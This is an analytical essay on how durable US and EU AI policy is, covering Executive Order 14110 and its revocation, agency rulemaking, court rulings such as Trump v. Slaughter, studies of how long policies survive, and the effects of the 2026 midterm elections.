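# Why policy towards transformative technologies is hard to predict, and the risk of relying on a favourable administration

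## What it means to rely on a policy trajectory

A policy trajectory is how the rules on a subject, and their enforcement, change over time. Anyone who builds, funds or campaigns about a new technology has to guess at that trajectory, because they commit money and effort years before they see the results. In the United States, the trajectory for artificial intelligence (AI) has been hard to predict. For example, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

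Most of Biden's order gave work to the government. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in its client note *United States*, counted 150 requirements on more than 50 federal agencies and other public bodies. But one part, section 4.2, applied to private companies (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from every company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This is roughly a large general-purpose AI model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

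Companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own threshold, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. A cluster at that capacity would need 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, and longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

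People began to organise their work around the order. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, and in September proposed turning it into a standing rule with quarterly reports. Officials estimated in the proposal (Federal Register, 2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, wrote voluntary guidance that, according to Baker McKenzie, companies widely use as a benchmark. Commerce also set up a US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned of a vacuum if the order was revoked.

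Trump revoked Order 14110 with a single line, item (ggg) in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In a later order, reproduced on Ballotpedia's page *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he put the number of Biden-era orders and memoranda on that list at 78. Order 14110 had lasted 448 days, and the reporting rule was still only a proposal when it was revoked. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order.

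Still, not everything disappeared with the order. The NIST guidance remained in place, although the review could cover it. Some developers had already submitted their first disclosures. Trump confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency on cyber attacks, which President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 and Biden's order had built on, remained in force. The definition of AI also stayed the same, because Biden and Trump took it from the same statute.

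### Who relies on what

A favourable administration is one whose current policy suits the party relying on it, whether that party wants fewer rules or more. For example, Biden's administration was favourable to a safety advocate who wanted reports from developers, while Trump's, at least in early 2025, was favourable to a developer who wanted to file none.

Data centre builders depend heavily on light regulation. On his second day in office, Trump announced Project Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in AI infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Data centres on that scale take years to build and longer to pay for themselves, so their owners need power, permits and regulation to stay favourable well past January 2029, when Trump's term ends. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants a single national standard for AI companies instead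 of differing state laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate deserves little weight as a forecast, but it suggests what the industry thinks is at stake.

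Compliance teams and safety advocates may count on strict rules in the same way. A company that had hired people to prepare quarterly reports had no federal report to prepare after January 2025. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, from the IAPP, a professional body for people who work on privacy and AI governance, reports disagreement among professionals in the field about what would follow. Some thought companies would feel free to push back against safety work, while others saw an opening for careful companies to keep shaping the rules. Advocates were arguably more exposed, because effort they spent defending an executive order could not also go into winning a statute, which would have been much harder to erase.

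How much any of this matters to a given party depends on its regulatory risk, which is the chance that rules or their enforcement change multiplied by what the change would cost. Suppose a software firm faces a 30% chance of a reversal that would cost it $10 million, and a data-centre builder faces the same chance with $2 billion at stake. The software firm's regulatory risk is $3 million, and the builder's is $600 million. Even a very likely change can matter little if the stakes are low. If 15 companies had shared the reporting rule's 5,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. The end of the rule was close to certain once Trump had won, but it could have made little difference to a developer's paperwork. An unlikely change in the rules on electricity supply could do a data-centre builder far more harm.

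The stakes on both sides are higher when a policy concerns a transformative technology, one that people expect to change the economy or society at least as much as electricity or the internet did. The definition is based on expectations because investors and legislators have to act before anyone knows the result. When Trump announced a new federal AI unit in October 2026, he remarked that many people think AI will matter more to human development than the industrial revolution did, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

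### How American rules get made

A US president could cancel a national AI policy in a sentence because the policy was an executive order. A president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but not to give them new ones. Biden could impose requirements on private developers only because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. Without such a statute, an order has little force outside the government. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that the order imposes no duties on private parties and alters no statute, because only Congress can change a statutory definition.

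An agency rule is harder to make but more durable. Once Congress has given an agency authority over a subject, the agency typically publishes a draft, collects public comments, and issues a final version that has the force of law. The Commerce Department took public comments on its draft reporting rule from 11 September to 11 October 2024. It had not issued the final version when Biden left office, so the incoming officials had no finished rule to repeal.

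For Congress to pass a statute, the House of Representatives and the Senate must approve the same text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate, members can also block most bills by refusing to end debate, known as a filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. Some bills easily get that many votes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data-centre power costs. Budget bills can avoid the filibuster through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority.

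Elections keep changing who holds these positions. Voters choose a president every four years, and the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two. The midterm election, halfway through a president's term, can leave the president in charge of the agencies and the veto while the other party runs Congress. This will be the case from January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their Senate total as 56 seats.

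States can also regulate business within their borders without federal permission. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Federal law can displace, or "preempt", state law. A federal "ceiling" stops states from setting stricter rules than Congress did, while a federal "floor" overrides only weaker state laws.

Who has the authority to preempt state AI laws is in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) follows a year of attempts to override these laws without a statute, through executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that the president and his agencies have no power to do this.

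The industry's experience with preemption shows that a friendly White House does not guarantee friendly law. On 1 July 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a reconciliation bill. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed the bill into law.

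State policy can change too. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it with a lighter version in May 2026, while lawsuits against the original were still pending. A state legislator may also object to the very idea of promising stability. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that one panelist, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, rejected a proposal to hold back state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

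### Where change comes from

Policy can change because different people take office, because the same people change their minds, or because the technology changes while the rule governing it stays the same.

Executive Order 14110 and the AI Diffusion Rule both ended because new people took office. The rule, issued by the Biden administration, set out which countries could receive American AI technology. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, saying that it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department tightened other semiconductor controls in the same announcement. The new officials dropped the rule but kept the aim of denying advanced chips to adversaries, so even a change of party did not reverse the whole policy.

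The Trump administration changed direction on AI in 2026 without an election putting new people in the White House. Trump had cancelled Biden's reporting duties, but on 2 June 2026 he signed an order under which AI developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026) titled her article *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing such models before release. "Drastically" may be too strong, because the scheme is voluntary and, as Tech Policy Press notes in *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*, a clause rules out mandatory licensing. Still, the direction changed and kept changing. By 3 December 2026, administration officials were agreeing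 dates with six technology companies for hiring external auditors under a voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The 10²⁶ threshold shows how a rule's effect can change while its text stays the same. In September 2024 Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It also expected more companies to exceed the threshold as the technology advanced, unless officials raised it. In July 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, put the same number into a bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act. A company that concluded in 2024 that the rules did not apply to it could find itself covered by the same wording a few years later.

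It helps to separate these causes because each needs to be monitored differently. Elections have set dates, so a planner knows when new people might arrive. Engineers can measure the growth of computing power and project it with some error. But an administration can change its mind at any time, and a planner who considers it friendly may well have stopped watching for that.

The remaining questions are how often policy changes, how fast and how far, and whether anyone can foresee the changes. Order 14110 is a single case, but it bears on all of them. It lasted under fifteen months and was repealed in a day. The reporting duties ended with it, but the guidance did not. The repeal was foreseeable, since the Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 platform, and the law firm Proskauer told readers before the inauguration that the reporting requirement would go with the order. The firm's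 lawyers were less sure what would follow. They thought lighter oversight "a good bet", a prediction that held for about sixteen months but has needed qualifying since June 2026.

This one case is a poor basis for estimating a general rate of policy change, because it is famous for the policy having ended. A fair estimate also has to count policies that lasted, such as the Defense Production Act, which was 73 years old when Biden used it to impose reporting requirements and which outlasted his order.

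## How easily each kind of policy can be undone

The Defense Production Act outlasted Biden's order partly because repealing a statute takes an act of Congress, while a president can cancel an order alone. *Public Health Policies Have a Shelf Life* (2026), a blog post by Arizona's public health association (AzPHA), divides federal policy into laws, regulations and executive orders, and rates executive orders as low in durability. Voluntary pledges, decisions not to enforce a law, and guidance are even less durable, at least on paper. The table ranks kinds of policy from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are approximate, and several of the cases below don't fit the ranking.

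| Policy | Who can undo it | How | Usual time | What courts require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Whoever made it | Stop complying | Immediate | Usually nothing |
| Non-enforcement | The agency | Start enforcing | Days | Very little |
| Guidance | The agency | Withdraw or rewrite the document | Days to months | Sometimes an explanation, if people have relied on it |
| Executive order | The president | Sign another order | One day | Legal authority for the new order |
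| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress and the president | A new round of rulemaking, or a joint resolution | A year or more, or a few months by resolution | A reasoned explanation from the agency |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or the courts | A new statute, or a ruling that the old one is unconstitutional | Months to decades | That the new statute is constitutional |

### Pledges, enforcement and guidance

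A company can drop a voluntary pledge at any time. If one of the six companies in the White House's AI accord never hires an external auditor, the accord gives the government no legal way to force it to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could argue that a company misled the public by breaking a published promise, but the FTC's leaders would have to choose to bring that case.

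Relying on non-enforcement is riskier for a company than it looks, because the law the company is breaking stays in force. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to leave a law unenforced. Officials can therefore adopt or drop such a policy without giving reasons. The federal government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, which is longer than a presidential term.

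In 2024, for example, Congress passed a law to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app, with fines for app stores of up to $5,000 per user. Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department in 2025 not to enforce it, and Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after his attorney general gave them written assurances. It is unclear whether those assurances would have bound the next attorney general.

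An agency can usually withdraw guidance without asking for public comments, since guidance has no legal force of its own. But courts may expect more of the agency if people have come to depend on the guidance. In 2012 the Obama administration used a departmental memo to create Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). The programme gave protection from deportation and permission to work to people who had come to the United States illegally as children. Trump's first administration tried to end it in 2017 with another memo.

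In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the Department of Homeland Security had not properly explained its decision to end DACA. Officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits, or how much some 700,000 people relied on the programme. The department could still have ended DACA by giving better reasons, but Trump had only seven months left in his term. Although DACA was created by a memo, it was harder to undo than most executive orders because so many people depended on it.

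### Executive orders and agency rules

Writing a new executive order can take long negotiations with agencies, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower notes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, but revoking an old one takes only a yes-or-no decision by the president. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* explains why others rarely manage to overturn an order. Courts cannot review an order under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies act, and opponents struggle to show that they have standing to sue. Congress can overturn an order by passing a law or refusing to fund it, but must first overcome its own divisions.

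Carrying out an order takes much longer than signing it. AzPHA gives the example of an order on dangerous biological research that Trump signed in May 2025. The White House released the policy implementing it only in the summer of 2026, about 15 months later, which is longer than Order 14110 was in force.

An agency repealing a rule generally has to repeat the steps it took to make it, and give its reasons. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a 1977 rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Reagan administration repealed it, arguing that manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held that repealing a rule calls for the same quality of reasoning as making one, and that officials should have considered requiring airbags alone.

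A new administration can change a rule without proving its predecessor wrong. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Federal Communications Commission had started to punish broadcasters for isolated swear words, which it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court held that an agency has to acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but does not have to show that the new one is better. It needs a fuller explanation if it is contradicting its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. A new administration can therefore reverse most rules, but it has to justify the change first, and a careless repeal can delay it by years.

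The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress quickly overturn a new agency rule. Congress has about 60 working days after receiving the rule to pass a resolution overturning it. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. If an administration finishes a rule in its last months, the next Congress gets a fresh chance to overturn it. Once a rule is overturned, the agency cannot reissue it in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Even if the Commerce Department had finished its AI reporting rule before Biden left office, Republicans could have overturned it quickly in 2025, and a later Democratic president would have found it harder to bring back.

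Some rules have little procedural protection against repeal. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual comment period, so the Commerce Department could move quickly against the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Investors who count on a rule lasting should check which procedures apply to it.

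### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A rule is safer if the people who could repeal it are hard to replace. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission that way in 1914. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and under the statute a president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president could choose the chair but often had to wait for vacancies to get a majority.

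When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. One Democrat resigned, and in March Trump fired the other two, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on firing commissioners was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so he must be able to remove the people who use it. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the limit.

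The ruling itself covers only the FTC. But the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The service's analysts expect the ruling to reach commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue in federal court. They list the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission among the bodies with similar protections against removal. This commission matters to anyone building a data centre because it regulates electricity transmission between states.

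The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court sided with one of its governors, whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads this decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. The decision does not guarantee that other agencies will keep their independence.

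The ruling makes it much faster to change who runs a commission, but not to repeal the rules it has already made. To repeal a rule, new commissioners still have to take comments and give the reasons that *State Farm* and *Fox* require. They can change guidance and enforcement much sooner. A party that saw a friendly commission as protection against a hostile president has therefore lost most of that protection.

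Congress could restore some of the agencies' independence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. Congress could also take back powers it has given to these agencies, although Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill.

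### How long executive orders last

The legal steps determine how quickly a president could revoke an order, but most presidents leave most orders alone. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method that can estimate how long orders last before being revoked and what affects that. Thrower found that both an order's own features and the later political climate mattered.

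Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected and extended her data to cover nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021. They found that presidents had never revoked about 75% of them. More than half of the revocations were by presidents of the same party as the order's signer, and 29% were by the signer. Much of this is probably housekeeping, but it does not fit the popular picture of each party undoing the other's orders.

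The 75% figure can mislead, because an order can remain unrevoked after it stops having any effect. In an appendix, Lowande and Poznansky note that a single order by Ronald Reagan in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House called them obsolete or inactive. Before 1986, a researcher would have counted them all as surviving, although they no longer did anything. Some of the orders that survive today must also have no effect.

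Presidents can also amend an order without revoking it. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% and amending 21%, with some overlap.

The explanations for revocation are less reliable than the counts. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's survival analysis, they could make the estimated effect of most political conditions positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent. They therefore switched to the simpler question of whether an order was revoked during the next full presidential term. The average chance was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress.

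They were mainly interested in what they call outcome immutability, the degree to which a policy's results remain after the policy is revoked. They classed an order's outcome as immutable if the order gave away government assets, moved or altered property, or assigned assets or staff to a particular purpose. Selling land would qualify, but setting up an advisory commission would not. About 41% of the orders met the test. Presidents revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the rest. The obvious explanation is that a president gains less by cancelling an order if doing so doesn't undo its results.

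One of their case studies concerns surplus military equipment that the federal government lends to local police. In 2015 Obama recalled items including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Police forces returned them within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped much of what it got back. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but that could not restore the scrapped equipment. A year and a half later, the value of controlled equipment in circulation had fallen slightly, from $1.17 billion to $1.13 billion.

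A policy can also last because it creates supporters who will fight for it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. The standard example is Social Security, whose tens of millions of recipients would punish any politician who tried to abolish it. Feedback can also work against a policy. In a hypothetical case from Lowande and Poznansky, a president opens an area of sea to oil drilling. The energy companies that invest there will defend the decision, while owners of beachfront property may organise against it. Both reactions are feedback, and a later government could in principle outbid or ignore either group, but the extraction itself is immutable because no government can put the oil back.

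The same distinction applies to AI. Exported advanced chips and published model weights are very hard to get back, whatever the next president orders, but a reporting requirement works only while someone enforces it. Executive Order 14110 mostly told agencies to study issues, write documents and collect information, so most of it would be easy to undo.

The estimates suggest that a change of party threatens policies more when their results can still be changed, but the difference between the two kinds of order was not statistically significant. Policies whose results can no longer be changed may also be at risk, because a president may enjoy revoking an opponent's order even if doing so achieves nothing, as Trump's revocation of the police equipment order suggests.

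The 75% figure may be too optimistic for an order signed today. Until the early 1950s, most orders had outcomes that could not be changed, but since Reagan's presidency only about one in five has. Presidents may also have become quicker to revoke their predecessors' orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Trump's list of 78 on his first day in 2025 is not exactly comparable because it included memoranda, but it is several times longer than any of these, and none of the survival studies covers it.

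### How long statutes last

Statutes are harder to repeal, but Congress often amends them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long significant laws lasted before Congress amended them. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones, which could entrench what they wanted. Thrower found nearly the opposite for executive orders. Orders written during conflict between the branches lasted longer, which she attributes to better quality and wider agreement.

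The two results may not conflict, since Maltzman and Shipan counted any amendment, including one that strengthened a law, while Thrower counted only revocations. A compromise could well be both hard to abolish and in constant need of adjustment. Still, bipartisan support may not keep the text of an AI law fixed. AI laws tend to be complex, and Maltzman and Shipan argue that complex laws are more likely to change because legislators cannot be sure of their effects.

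The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead used old newspapers and reference books to list Congress's major repeals between 1877 and 2012, and summarised the results in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*. Repeals came in bursts, and were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned from a long period in the minority. Tax laws and wartime laws were especially likely to be repealed.

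The two political conditions reinforced each other. Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly out of power. In the statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity at that point would have raised the probability of repeal by an estimated 208%, roughly tripling it. Greater unity made no estimated difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Even after tripling, the probability of repeal in any given year could still be low.

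Congress can weaken a statute without repealing it, by cutting its funding or changing one important clause. In 2017, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, but later that year they used a tax bill to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Courts can also remove part of a statute. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on firing FTC commissioners after it had been law for 111 years.

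### Laws that move before they apply

Legislators often pass a technology law years before its main duties begin, and they can change their minds in the meantime. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for providers of "high-risk" systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI that was part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

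An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so it was not simply a retreat by the EU. A company that had treated the timetable in the 2024 text as fixed would have been wrong by 16 months on one deadline and a year on the other.

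Colorado's AI Act changed even more. The version that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems, starting on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the act with a lighter version, before the original duties took effect. Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers throughout.

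In both places, companies had to decide whether to prepare for duties that might not take effect on time. A statute that has been on the books for years can still be easy to undo if its main provisions have not yet taken effect, because nobody has built a business around complying with them and regulators have no enforcement record to defend.

### The evidence that policies last

The strongest evidence for stability comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. He looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, which would skew a comparison of all the policies that passed with all those that failed. Whether a policy gets 49.9%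 or 50.1% is largely luck, so the narrow losers are a good guide to what would have happened to the narrow winners if they had lost.

A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place. So were just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed, because they had passed at a later date. Winning one close vote therefore changed the law a century later in about four cases out of ten. The effect was similar across policy topics and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Smaller samples of laws from Congress and referendums abroad showed much the same pattern.

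Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years, meaning that the gap between winning and losing proposals in how likely they are to be law shrinks to about half in that time. The gap is complete on the day of the vote, when one proposal is law and the other is not. It shrinks mainly because losing proposals pass later, and most of the shrinking happens in the first few decades. The half-life cannot mean that half of all policies disappear within 50 years if nearly 80% of the winners survive for 100.

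His explanation is that people stop paying attention. A policy gets on the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest tends to fall afterwards. Advocates and legislators turn to other issues, and the policy stays in place even if voters would no longer choose it. He found no sign that policies changed people's minds or built up their own support over time. That counts against policy feedback as a general explanation for why laws last, although feedback may well explain why a programme as large as Social Security has lasted.

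Freitas-Groff's result is consistent with the quick end of Order 14110. He chose his cases by how close the vote was, without regard to what happened later, whereas people discuss Order 14110 because Trump revoked it. The policies Freitas-Groff studied were also harder to undo. Repealing a state law takes at least a vote in the legislature, and in California the legislature generally cannot repeal a voters' initiative without going back to the voters. Trump could revoke Order 14110 without any vote, which may be part of why it ended so quickly.

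The studies also define survival differently. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is still in place, while Maltzman and Shipan look at whether the original bargain is intact. The EU's AI Act has survived by his standard but lasted two years by theirs. A campaigner who wants some regulation of high-risk AI might prefer Freitas-Groff's measure, but a company that has to meet a deadline needs Maltzman and Shipan's.

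The attention that AI policy attracts is the main reason to doubt that Freitas-Groff's result carries over to it. He found that policies persisted less when they directly affected more people, got more news coverage before the vote, or were likely to attract more interest afterwards. He also found that when Congress rejected a proposal, it often passed a weaker version later, so the initial defeat mattered less than it did in the states. Major AI policies affect many people, attract growing interest and leave plenty of room for bargaining over details, so they should be less stable than policies decided by a typical state referendum, although his data cannot show by how much.

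Obscure AI provisions have a better chance of lasting. The definition of artificial intelligence that Biden and Trump both used, for example, comes from a defence bill that Congress passed at the end of Trump's first term.

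## What elections change, and what they leave in place

An election changes who holds the powers to write, fund, enforce and defend rules. It doesn't change the rules themselves, and policy changes only when the winners use those powers. A new president can use some of them within hours, but others take years or need the agreement of the losing side.

### How turnover becomes regulatory change

The majority party in each chamber of Congress chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing. Most bills die because nobody schedules them, so a new majority can kill a proposal without voting on it. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025 and 2026, wanted to override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to replace him, has opposed doing so, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

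Presidents usually need the Senate's consent to fill the top jobs in agencies. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, but he cannot seat new ones if the Senate refuses. Refusing gives the Senate little power over an agency whose leaders want to do less. In August 2026 the FTC's only two members announced that it would stop bringing "disparate impact" cases, which concern practices that harm one group more than others even if nobody intended it. The law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that a Democratic Senate cannot reverse that statement. The Senate can only influence who makes the next one, and if it rejects every nominee, the same two commissioners could well stay in charge.

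An agency keeps its legal powers when its budget shrinks, but it has fewer people to use them. Jones Walker advises companies to watch funding for NIST's technical staff, for FTC enforcement, and for federal lawsuits against state AI laws.

Congressional investigations can bring documents to the attention of people who can act on them, even though the investigations themselves produce no rules. Most companies will never receive a congressional subpoena, but one that does may find that state attorneys general, customers and plaintiffs' lawyers are interested in the same records.

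A new administration can also quickly change sides in court. In 2018 Trump's Justice Department sued California over its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. Biden's Justice Department dropped the case on 8 February 2021, 19 days after he took office. The department now has an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and a president elected in 2028 could abandon its cases just as quickly. A developer that ignores a state law because the task force might defeat it is therefore also depending on the result of that election.

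Workers can still sue under federal employment discrimination statutes after a new administration changes its enforcement priorities. An employer that stops checking its hiring software for bias therefore risks lawsuits even if the FTC takes no action.

Turnover in the states works through the same powers, and a Republican president cannot veto it. Democrats won five Republican-held attorney general's offices in November 2026, in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to WilmerHale. Eleven new attorneys general take office in January. In Texas, where the attorney general enforces the state's AI statute, Nathan Johnson has promised a 30-day audit of consumer, competition and employment law for gaps on AI. Michigan's Eli Savit has promised to issue rules on the misuse of AI within 100 days, and neither plan requires action by Congress.

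### Why the president's party usually loses ground

The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that, after the 2026 vote, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson said his party had needed to defy "more than a century of midterm history".

Political scientists have several explanations for why the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and all of them probably contribute. Some people who voted for the winning presidential candidate stay at home two years later. Others use the midterm to judge the president and the economy. A third group deliberately votes for the other party as a check on the president.

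The balancing explanation fits with thermostatic opinion, the tendency of the public to want less of a policy as government supplies more of it, and the reverse. Christopher Wlezien set out the idea in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). Surveys usually ask whether government should do more or less, and he treated the answer as a gap:

R = P* − P

How much more policy the public says it wants (R) depends on the gap between the amount it wants (P*) and the amount it is getting (P), so R falls if P rises and P* stays the same. Wlezien tested this on American survey questions about whether government was spending too much or too little. He could not observe P* directly, so he controlled for things that should affect it, such as dislike of the Soviet Union in the case of defence. Support for more spending fell after spending rose, and rose after spending fell. This pattern appeared for defence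 and for a group of social programmes taken together, so it holds in some policy areas but not necessarily all.

Suppose the average voter wants AI regulation at 6 on a ten-point scale and thinks it is at 5, a gap of 1. If a new government cuts regulation to 3, the gap grows to 3 even though nobody has changed their mind. If people then become frightened of the technology and want regulation at 8, the gap grows to 5.

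In October 2026, 66% of registered voters in one survey wanted more AI regulation, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026). That figure alone cannot show whether voters were reacting to the Trump administration's light regulation or to AI itself. If light regulation was the main cause, a strict federal law in 2027 would satisfy many of these voters, and advocates could not count on 66% support for the next law. If the main cause was fear of the technology, demand for regulation could keep growing however much Congress did.

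Thermostatic opinion also depends on people noticing what government does. Voters can see a data centre, but few could say what an export-control rule requires.

### The elections of 3 November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

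The published totals differ because news organisations and law firms counted at different times. On the morning after the vote, International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 228 to 139 in the House and 54 to 44 in the Senate. WilmerHale, writing on 24 November, gives 256 to 169 and 55 to 44, with ten House seats and one Senate seat unassigned. (It dates these figures to 1 November, two days before the election, which must be a slip.) The November policy roundup by Lau and colleagues gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats. None of these is a certified total. Democrats control both chambers on every count, but one Senate seat more or less changes how many Republicans they have to persuade.

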